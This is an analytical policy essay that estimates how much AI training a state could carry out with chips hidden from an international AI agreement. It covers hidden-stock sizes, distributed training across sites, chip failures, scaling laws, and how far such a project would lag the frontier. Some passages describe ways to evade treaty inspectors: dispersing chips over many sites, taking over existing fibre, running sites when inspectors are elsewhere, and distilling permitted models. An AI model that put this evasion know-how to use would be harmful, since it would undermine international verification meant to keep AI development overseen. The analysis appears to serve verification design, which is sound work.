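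If an agreement were signed soon, a reasonable central guess for the hidden stock at its start seems to be in the low hundreds of thousands of H100e. Keeping the stock as low as 10,000 would take unusually good verification. A million is possible, but it would require a government to take control of most of the chips that smugglers have brought in, or an accounting failure on a similar scale. These estimates are rough, and better records could change them a good deal.

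### The same share of a larger stock

The later an agreement is signed, the more chips a state could hide, even if inspectors miss the same share of the world's stock. One per cent of that stock was about 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025. In the AI 2040 scenario, it would be 2 million at the start of 2029. If compute then grew another hundredfold by 2033, as Forethought calculates from the plan, it would be 200 million.

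The last step requires the state to keep diverting one per cent of new production once the agreement is in force. If inspectors can track each new chip from the factory, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible, the hidden stock stops growing on the day the agreement starts. So the size of the world's stock on that day matters more than its size later.

The same one per cent would supply ten times as many chips in 2029 as in 2025. Waiting until then would help a state with an absolute requirement, but not one whose requirement is relative.

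A fixed limit becomes harder for inspectors to enforce each year as the world's compute grows. To keep the hidden stock below 100,000 H100e, they would have had to account for 99.5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and in 2029 they would have to account for 99.95 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small enough fraction of the total could fall within the margin of error of the verification methods. Faster chips don't help. If each chip in 2029 did the work of ten H100s, inspectors would have a tenth as many chips to count, but only 10,000 hidden chips would be enough to reach the limit.

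## From a number of chips to a quantity of training

One line of multiplication converts a hidden stock of chips into an amount of training:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × share of time running × seconds

An H100e has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. A project that ran 100,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation for 180 days (15.6 million seconds) without a break would perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Halving any one of these factors would halve the total.

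| Hidden stock | Training in 180 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | About three times GPT-4 |
| 100,000 H100e | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | Slightly more than Grok 4 |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 6 × 10^27 FLOP | About twelve times Grok 4 |

The comparisons rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures, and some of the estimates are based on little evidence. Epoch AI labels its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

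Chip-hours provide a rough check on the Grok 4 comparison. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours. The middle stock, 100,000 H100s running for 180 days, supplies 432 million, which makes it worth 1.75 Grok 4s instead of 1.2. For both estimates to be right, xAI must have reached 57 per cent utilisation or done some of the work in a faster, less precise number format. The comparisons in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

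Grok 4's training run is still the largest Epoch AI knows of, and there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for October 2026, which only the largest reference stock could match in 180 days. But the trend is a poor guide to any single model. For example, Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's.

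### How much of the peak speed a project gets

An H100 works faster on 8-bit numbers than on the 16-bit numbers used to define the H100e. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives its peak speed as 1,513 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 989 trillion at 16 bits. A project that can train well in 8-bit arithmetic therefore gets up to about 50% more computation from the same chips. MiniMax-M2 is the only model in the paper's sample whose developer reported training this way.

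Utilisation is more likely to be lower than expected. Epoch AI assumed 40 per cent for an all-out American national project, but Denain and Wu assumed only 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. If a hidden project has to take whatever chips it can get, its utilisation will probably be closer to Denain and Wu's range.

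Reinforcement learning lowers the figure further. The model has to generate many attempts at each task, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage, and a technical appendix uses a lower range, 1 to 10 per cent. A project that puts half its chip time into reinforcement learning will perform far fewer operations than the table implies, though its model may be no worse.

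### Splitting a run between sites

A building that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide, so a state would probably spread the middle stock of 100,000 H100e over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. At that size, the state would need 20 sites.

In the standard method of joint training, every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each batch, the sites exchange the parameter changes they have computed, and none continues until the exchange is complete. A large run can have hundreds of thousands of batches, so a slow link delays the whole run. Over a typical home connection, a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years to train this way, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet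 scale?* (2025).

A state could build faster links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites on a dedicated fibre network 4,800 km long. Each exchange between sites would take less than a quarter of a second, against about five seconds of computation per batch, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested joint training in two data centres 1,000 km apart. A covert project could afford the cable, but crews digging trenches between unexplained buildings would attract attention, so taking over existing fibre would be safer.

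The sites can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), each site trains alone for, say, 100 steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters and all restart from the merged model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated the link speed that sites training a model with 405 billion parameters would need to spend 95 per cent of their time computing. The standard method needed 324 gigabits per second. DiLoCo needed 34 if the sites merged their models every 100 steps, and 13 if they merged every 300, which is close to the 10 gigabits per second of an ordinary business line.

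Merging less often can reduce a model's quality. Charles and colleagues compared models by their loss, a measure of prediction error. With eight copies merging every 30 steps, the loss was 3.9 per cent higher than under the standard method for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 per cent higher at 2.4 billion. With two copies and 10 billion parameters, it was slightly lower than under the standard method. According to the scaling law they fitted, making up the 1.1 per cent difference would take about 25 per cent more compute.

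Epoch AI reads the same experiments less favourably and estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as a 1.5-fold cut in compute. It extrapolates "naively" to a sixfold cut at 10,000 sites. The same rule gives a factor of 1.8 for 20 sites and 2.8 for 200. Under MIRI's draft treaty, 10,000 H100e would be made up of 625 permitted sets of 16 chips. The rule gives a factor of 3.5 for that many sets, so 180 days of training would be equivalent to slightly less than GPT-4's training. Each set would also need enough memory for the whole model, unless the project divided the model between sets. All the factors above 1.5 are extrapolated well beyond the eight copies in the experiments.

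Newer results are better for a cheating state. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google matched the standard method with eight separate groups of chips on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Those models are small by frontier standards, but in both Google papers the penalty tends to shrink as models grow.

The largest training runs over the ordinary internet have still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. In one of them, INTELLECT-1, the participants alternated between 38 minutes of computing and seven minutes of merging their work. These runs seem to be small more because the organisers had few chips than because of any limit of the method. The largest active network Epoch AI found was running at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, and 10,000 H100e at 40 per cent utilisation would be more than four times as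 fast.

A dispersed project still performs all its operations, so it could exceed a treaty's compute threshold by a wide margin and have a weaker model than that much compute would normally produce.

### Mixed chips, breakdowns and power

Counting in H100-equivalents already accounts for the lower speed of older chips, but mixing old and new chips causes a further loss because the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of Google's own AI chips, with the slowest group 18 per cent slower than the fastest and some random variation in speed added. When every group waited for the rest, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. When the system merged whatever updates had arrived after a short grace period, the chips worked all the time and the test scores were about the same. Without the grace period, the average score on image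 tasks was 25.7 instead of 37.0.

An 18 per cent gap is small compared with the difference between an H100 and a gaming card, which has about a third of the speed and slower connections. Instead of using its worst chips for pre-training, a project might do better to use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because this needs much less communication. In its INTELLECT-2 run, the American start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines, and the ones generating attempts supplied four times as much compute as the ones updating the model.

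Chips also fail. If each one has a single interruption a year, a cluster of 150,000 has one every three and a half minutes. Douillard and colleagues simulated what this does to a run:

| How the run handles a failure | Useful time, 150,000 chips | Useful time, 300,000 chips | Useful time, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops | 72% | 57% | 27% |
| The run reorganises and continues without the affected chips | 88% | 80% | 58% |
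| Eight independent groups, of which only one is affected | 98% | 96% | 88% |

A hidden project can't call in the manufacturer's engineers or send back a faulty server, so it should expect more interruptions. The simulated loss depends on the number of chips multiplied by the failure rate, so 150,000 chips that fail twice as often as normal lose as much time as 300,000 that fail at the normal rate. With good software, this loss is small. But the simulation assumes that failed chips return to service after a delay, and a project without spare parts will lose some for good.

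Power limits how many of the remaining chips can run at once. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours, or about 1.26 kilowatts per chip. At that rate the middle stock would draw 126 megawatts, and a state that could conceal only 100 megawatts would have to leave a fifth of its chips idle. It could also run some sites intermittently, when power was available or inspectors were elsewhere. Douillard and colleagues tested a varying number of groups in an experiment that imitated a cycle of day and night. The number rose from four to as many as 16 and fell again, with no drop in quality and almost no wasted time.

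The next table combines these losses for 100,000 H100e running for 180 days. The cases are rough judgements based on the measurements above.

| | Well-run project | Middling project | Struggling project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, including the effect of mixed chips | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of time running despite breakdowns | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| Share of chips with power | 100% | 90% | 75% |
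| Extra compute needed because of dispersal | None | 1.25 times | 1.8 times |
| Equivalent training at a single site | 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even the struggling project does four times as much training as GPT-4 received, and the middling one does a little over half as much as Grok 4 received. The best case yields about six times as much training as the worst, a smaller range than the uncertainty about how many chips a state could hide. A stock of 10,000 chips would fit in one or two buildings and avoid most of the dispersal penalty. A stock of a million, at 5,000 chips a site, would need 200 sites and would lose more training to both merging and breakdowns.

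### Why time is only a partial substitute for chips

10,000 H100e running for five years provide as much compute as 100,000 running for six months, but the five-year run usually produces a worse model because it has to use the methods that existed when it began.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a run is worth continuing. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a deadline T and can start at any time S before it. A later start gives better methods but fewer days of training. If progress multiplies the value of each operation by e^g every year, the result is proportional to

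e^(gS) × (T − S)

which is greatest when T − S = 1/g. The best length for a run is therefore one divided by the rate of progress, and it doesn't depend on the deadline. With their estimates for progress in both chips and methods, the answer was 1.2 years. Epoch AI later updated it to 8.6 months, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2, because methods had been improving faster than the original paper assumed.

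A hidden project with a fixed stock can't buy better chips, so it gains from waiting only through better training methods. Epoch AI's central estimate is that these methods improve threefold a year, which makes g about 1.1 and the best run length about 11 months. If a project has three years until its deadline, a run that starts at once gets three years of training with today's methods. A run that starts after 25 months gets only 11 months of training, but each operation is worth about ten times as much, so the run achieves the equivalent of about three times as much training.

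Sevilla and colleagues think their limits are, if anything, too generous, because bugs force developers to discard finished work and uncertainty makes long commitments unwise. They assume a fixed deadline, which a hidden project may not have. But a project without a deadline still has to decide whether to continue an old run or start a new one with better methods.

Under a managed-pace agreement, the limit on run length applies more or less in full, because the declared projects keep publishing better methods. A halt weakens the limit by slowing that improvement. If the ban on research held progress to 1.5-fold a year, the best run length would rise to about two and a half years. If methods stopped improving altogether, this argument would set no limit, and the five-year run on 10,000 H100e would be worth as much as the six-month run on 100,000, provided the chips lasted that long. The smallest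 reference stock is therefore much more serious under a long halt than its 180-day figure suggests.

A state with many chips and little time faces a different limit, because in a large enough training run, moving data between chips takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run. A million H100e would perform only 3 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, so none of the reference stocks comes near the limit.

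### Experiments use most of the chips

The calculation so far assumes that the whole stock of chips goes into one training run, but AI companies use much of their compute for other work. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went to the final training runs of the models it released. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculate that final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's spending and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's.

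The rest went to experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Some of it went to derisking runs, which test a method before the developer commits to a full-sized run. Final runs may also be shrinking as a share of total compute. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, despite the smaller final run, because OpenAI's projected research spending on compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

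Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, and that final runs account for a larger share of operations because they use chips more efficiently than experiments do. But the spending shares are a better guide for a state dividing up a fixed stock of chips, because spending on rented chips is a reasonable measure of chip-hours.

At MiniMax's ratio, a project that used all its chips for a 180-day final run would need about 2.2 years in total, most of it for experiments. At OpenAI's ratio, it would need about five years. At these ratios, a project that had to finish within a year could give the final run only 10 to 23 per cent of its chip-hours. With the middling losses above, 100,000 H100e would then yield a final run of between 5 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than GPT-4's training compute but at most about a quarter of Grok 4's. With 10,000 H100e, the final run would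 be smaller than GPT-4's.

A secret project could probably do better than those ratios. OpenAI was exploring many directions at the frontier, whereas a state might want one model and already know roughly how to build it. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend less on experiments for this reason. MiniMax, which Anthropic says collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from, fits that expectation, but Z.ai, also a follower, has a ratio close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure also includes a large and uncertain estimate for its video models, and without that estimate its share drops to about 12 per cent. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

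The saving would be greatest under a managed pace, where other people's published experiments show which methods work. Under a halt, a project that has passed the frozen frontier has nobody to copy, so it must run its own experiments. It could skip the derisking runs and put most of its chip-hours into a single attempt, but it might learn after five months that the method doesn't work at full size.

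## From a gap in compute to a gap in capability

A model's quality is not proportional to the compute used to train it. Researchers have measured the relationship by training hundreds of small models and fitting curves to the results. Estimates of how far behind a hidden project would be usually start from these curves, called scaling laws.

### What the formula predicts

In pre-training, a model reads text and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with loss L therefore gives the right token a typical probability of e^−L, so a lower loss means better prediction.

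Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and training tokens, because no model can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it is trained on more text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, which more compute can lower.

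Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow together, and that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, and it performed better with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text.

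The form of the equation has lasted better than the numbers they put in it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made the error worse. The published numbers also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, though Hoffmann's team had given Chinchilla only 20. The corrected fit, which does imply about 20, is

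L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

If the developer always chooses the best split between N and D, the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α + β)), or C^−0.178, where C is training compute. Cutting compute by a factor of 10 therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^0.178, or about 1.5, and cutting it by a factor of 100 multiplies the loss by about 2.3. Hoffmann's original exponents would give 1.4 and 2.0, so the correction makes a small hidden stock look slightly worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the same equation to a different collection of text, and its exponents also give about 1.5 and 2.3.

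For the three reference stocks, each running for 180 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the corrected formula predicts the following:

| Hidden stock | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 0.069 | 1.886 | 15.2% |
| 100,000 H100e | 0.046 | 1.863 | 15.5% |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 0.030 | 1.847 | 15.8% |

The middle row describes a run more than 10,000 times larger than any in the data, so the third decimal place means little. But the pattern that each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss is probably the best-supported part of this chain of estimates.

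### Why loss is a poor measure of capability

Total loss understates how much capability a state would gain from having a million hidden chips rather than 10,000. The loss would be almost the same in both cases, but it is an average over all tokens, and any decent model can predict most of the tokens in ordinary text. The few that require knowledge or reasoning barely affect the average, though they may determine whether the model can do a job at all.

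Small improvements also compound over a long task. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes 37 per cent of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 90 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses emergent abilities (skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size) and inverse scaling (tasks on which bigger models do worse), neither of which a smooth curve for loss would predict.

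The formula also leaves out post-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 and then used reinforcement learning to turn it into R1, which came out a month later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 20 per cent more training compute than V3. R1 was much better than V3, by about as much as the frontier now improves in half a year, whereas a scaling law for pre-training would predict a tiny gain from that much extra compute.

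### From a compute gap to months behind

The usual way round the problem is to skip loss and measure the gap in time. If a hidden project has a tenth of the frontier's effective compute, one can ask how long ago the frontier had that amount. The frontier model of that date shows roughly what the project could build:

months behind = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

With training compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold gap in compute then puts a project about 10 months behind, and a hundredfold gap about 20 months. This assumes the project uses the same methods as everyone else. If its methods are a year out of date, it needs three times the compute for the same result, which adds five months.

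The answer depends a good deal on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6 times | 8 months | 16 months |
| 5 times | 3 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 3.2 times | 3 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| None | 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |

If the largest declared training runs grow as fast as the total stock of chips, the third row is close to Plan A before 2033, and the fourth row is close to it after 2033.

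When progress at the frontier slows, the same gap in effective compute means a longer lag, but the hidden model is no worse. A model with a tenth of the frontier's effective compute is ten months behind at the present pace and 25 months behind if compute is frozen. The length of the lag matters to a rival racing to fix its software, but much less to a state that needs a fixed level of capability.

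On trend, a frontier training run in October 2026 would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A 180-day run on 100,000 H100e would produce a model about eight months behind that trend if nothing went wrong, or 12 months behind with the middling losses from dispersal and breakdowns. A project that had only a year and spent most of its chip-hours on experiments would be 15 to 19 months behind. The smallest chip stock would produce a model about 19 months behind even if all 180 days went into one perfect run. The largest would produce one roughly level with the frontier.

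These figures are for a model finished today. Under a managed pace, the project would fall further behind over time, because its stock of compute is fixed and its effective compute grows only threefold a year while the frontier's grows 15-fold. A project that starts 10 months behind would be 17 months behind after one year and 24 months behind after two, having made about 10 months of frontier progress in those two years.

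### Checking the conversion against real models

The best measure to check against is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. At that rate, a tenfold gap in compute should correspond to about 12 points.

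Companies often release a small and a large model together, built with much the same methods, and the pairs give a direct test. The last column here scales the difference in score to a tenfold difference in compute, using Epoch AI's figures:

| Pair of models | Ratio of training compute | Difference in ECI | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 13 and 70 billion parameters (Meta, 2023) | 5.1 | 8 | 11 |
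| Qwen, 7 and 14 billion (Alibaba, 2023) | 2.5 | 6 | 16 |
| Yi, 6 and 34 billion (01.AI, 2023) | 4.7 | 13 | 19 |
| gpt-oss, 20 and 120 billion (OpenAI, 2025) | 8.9 | 4 | 4 |

The Llama pair matches the prediction almost exactly, but that is partly luck. Three of the four pairs come from 2023, when the frontier was rising by only about 6 points a year. At that pace, 11 points would have equaled nearly two years of progress rather than 10 months. In some pairs, the model that used more compute scored lower. Meta's Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as much compute as Llama 4 Maverick but scored 2.5 points lower.

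Differences between companies can be larger still. xAI and Anthropic announced Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week apart in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used about ten times as much training compute, yet Claude scored almost three points higher. On average, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of something like a year, but differences in skill between teams can erase that lead.

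### How far behind the laggards are

Developers who already work with much less compute than the leaders are the nearest thing to a natural experiment on hidden projects. Most are Chinese, and most publish their models' weights (the parameters), so anyone can download and run the models.

Epoch AI measured the lag of these open-weight models for each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter test that required the open model to score higher than the closed one. The average gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress on the frontier's trend, so four months is at the low end of these estimates.

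Other measurements give somewhat different answers:

| Comparison | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 to 6 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

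The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks in five fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the cyber lag was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk, but it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. These results overlap heavily, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the same few companies appear in every row of the table.

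A percentage gap between two models' scores isn't very informative unless you know how fast scores rise. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models are 2.7 per cent apart, and some people think there is hardly a gap at all. But when Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 3 per cent below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, the difference was equivalent to more than four months of progress.

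### Less compute than the results suggest

China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or about 9 per cent of the world's stock. If American companies held most of the rest, they had roughly ten times as much compute as China, and the conversion puts China 10 months behind. That is reasonably close to the measured lag of seven or eight months.

Individual models, however, can be much closer to the frontier than their training compute suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about one eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5 and less than one eightieth of its figure for Grok 4. After allowing for growth at the frontier between the release dates, the conversion would put Kimi K2.5 14 months behind if GPT-5 was typical of the frontier, and 24 months behind if Grok 4 was. But Kimi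 K2.5 scored 148, above Grok 4 and two points below GPT-5, which put it only six to eight months behind.

The smallest reference stock could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in 17 days at 40 per cent utilisation. This is worrying for anyone designing inspections, because it suggests that 10,000 hidden chips would be more than enough for a state content to stay half a year behind. However, a hidden project might not get the help that Moonshot had.

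Some of the help came from published research, such as Hoffmann's result on model size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that adopting this result was equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model. Any competitor could adopt it by reading Hoffmann's paper. A hidden project would get this kind of help under Plan A, but not under a halt that stopped the research.

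Rivals' models may have helped as well. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of doing this with millions of exchanges (see Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026)). Under Plan A, a government could collect the permitted models' outputs through an ordinary company and pass them to the hidden site. But millions of suspicious queries might expose the scheme, and distillation may not transfer the abilities a state most wants. Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

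Benchmarks also make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which included some that outside developers could not have trained their models on. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than published scores show. A state planning a real operation needs the model to work on problems it hasn't seen, and for that purpose a measured lag of four to six months may really be eight to twelve.

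Selection also favors the open-weight frontier, which is the best result from perhaps a dozen competing companies, whereas a hidden project gets one attempt at a time. In March and April 2026, the main models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax scored between 146 and 151. The gap between the best and worst of these equals about four months of progress, and that excludes any company that failed altogether.

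Unlike Moonshot, a government can pool chips and staff now divided among competitors, and it can order its intelligence services to steal what it can't work out. Running 100,000 H100e for 180 days would provide about 100 times the compute used to train Kimi K2.5. Under a managed pace, a lag of about a year seems a fair central guess for such a project's first model, though anything from six to 18 months is quite possible.

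### When the frontier stops moving

Under a halt, the conversion into months no longer describes how far behind a project will stay. The gap becomes a fixed distance, and any improvement in the project's own methods shortens it. If those methods improve m-fold a year, and the project always trains for the same length of time, it catches up after

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(m)

If methods kept improving threefold a year, as they do now, a tenfold gap would close in about two years and a hundredfold gap in about four. But that pace depends on a worldwide research community with enormous amounts of compute, and a halt would shut down most of that research. If methods improved 1.5-fold a year, the same gaps would take about six and eleven years to close. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a hidden project's methods become ten to a hundred times more efficient over a decade, which is equivalent to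 improving 1.26- to 1.58-fold a year. Longer training runs would shorten all of these times.

Borrowing would still help a hidden project at first, because existing models would remain in use under MIRI's draft and the project could learn from their outputs and from everything published before the treaty. That might bring it close to the frozen frontier within months, even with the smallest stock. To go further, it would have to discover things for itself, and the record of today's laggards is little help in predicting how fast it would do so. Chinese companies have shown that they can follow a leader on a fraction of the compute, but not that they could have got there first. Epoch AI found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

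The other side's ability to prepare also changes. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good. Under a managed pace, if a hidden project is a year behind, its rivals have a year to prepare in the same way. Once a project passes a frozen frontier, its rivals have no better model to prepare with, and they may not know they need one.

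## How better algorithms lower the compute needed

How soon a hidden project could pass a frozen frontier depends on how fast its training methods improve, and nobody knows that rate to within a factor of ten. Researchers measure progress in algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of capability and tracking how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. Better training data counts as progress too, since it also reduces the compute needed.

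The measured fall in compute depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the gain would have been smaller with an easier target and much larger with a harder one, because an old method may need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target.

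### Three, six or sixty times a year

The usual estimate is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance threefold each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training. In the preferred version of the paper's statistical model, the compute needed halves about every eight months. The combined range for the ten best-fitting versions is 1.5 to 17.6 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of 250-fold at the fast end and 1.6-fold at the slow end.

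A newer estimate, about sixfold a year, is the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They scored each model by the method behind the ECI and fitted

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with a single recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weak point is the estimate of k, which is based on only 12 models. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain most of the progress, and the estimated yearly reduction is much larger. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of four a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. With statistical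 error included, the range is 1 to 50.

The highest estimates are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a dozen capability levels, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average weighted by the author's judgement.

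Much of the difference comes from what each estimate measures. MIRI's covers catching up to a capability that someone already has, so it includes the savings from copying and distillation. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast methods improve at the frontier, so they excluded models they knew were distilled. The newer data also includes reasoning models, which perform better for the same amount of training compute partly because they use more compute each time they run.

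MIRI's method can give badly wrong estimates for a single level of capability, and one of its trend lines shows the compute needed falling 30,000-fold a year. The first model on that line was Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with a fraction of the compute. The drop was so steep because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because training methods had improved tenfold in a week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader argued that Grok 3 and one of the Llama models accounted for the whole result. The author reran the numbers without them and got 44-fold a year instead of nearly 60, with the median still at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim. A direct comparison also supports a fast rate. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute,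 or roughly a 40-fold reduction a year. The author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

Other evidence suggests much slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on every combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over those years and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, but the latest recipe and data together reduced it only 1.57-fold a year relative to those of 2019. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so they expect that they missed gains that appear in larger models or on harder tasks. They also left out post-training, where much recent progress has occurred.

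Several other estimates cluster around three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement is misleading because some of them measure gains in the efficiency of training a model and others measure gains in the efficiency of running one.

Perhaps the best single estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who worked on some of the other estimates. It suggests that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. This covers all training, including post-training. The author adds that his answer might change from day to day.

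### The crossing time

The formula for catching up with a frozen frontier works for any fixed capability. The gap is then the compute that the capability takes with today's methods, divided by what the hidden project can perform. If methods improve m-fold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of m^t in t years, so it closes after

t = ln(gap) ÷ ln(m)

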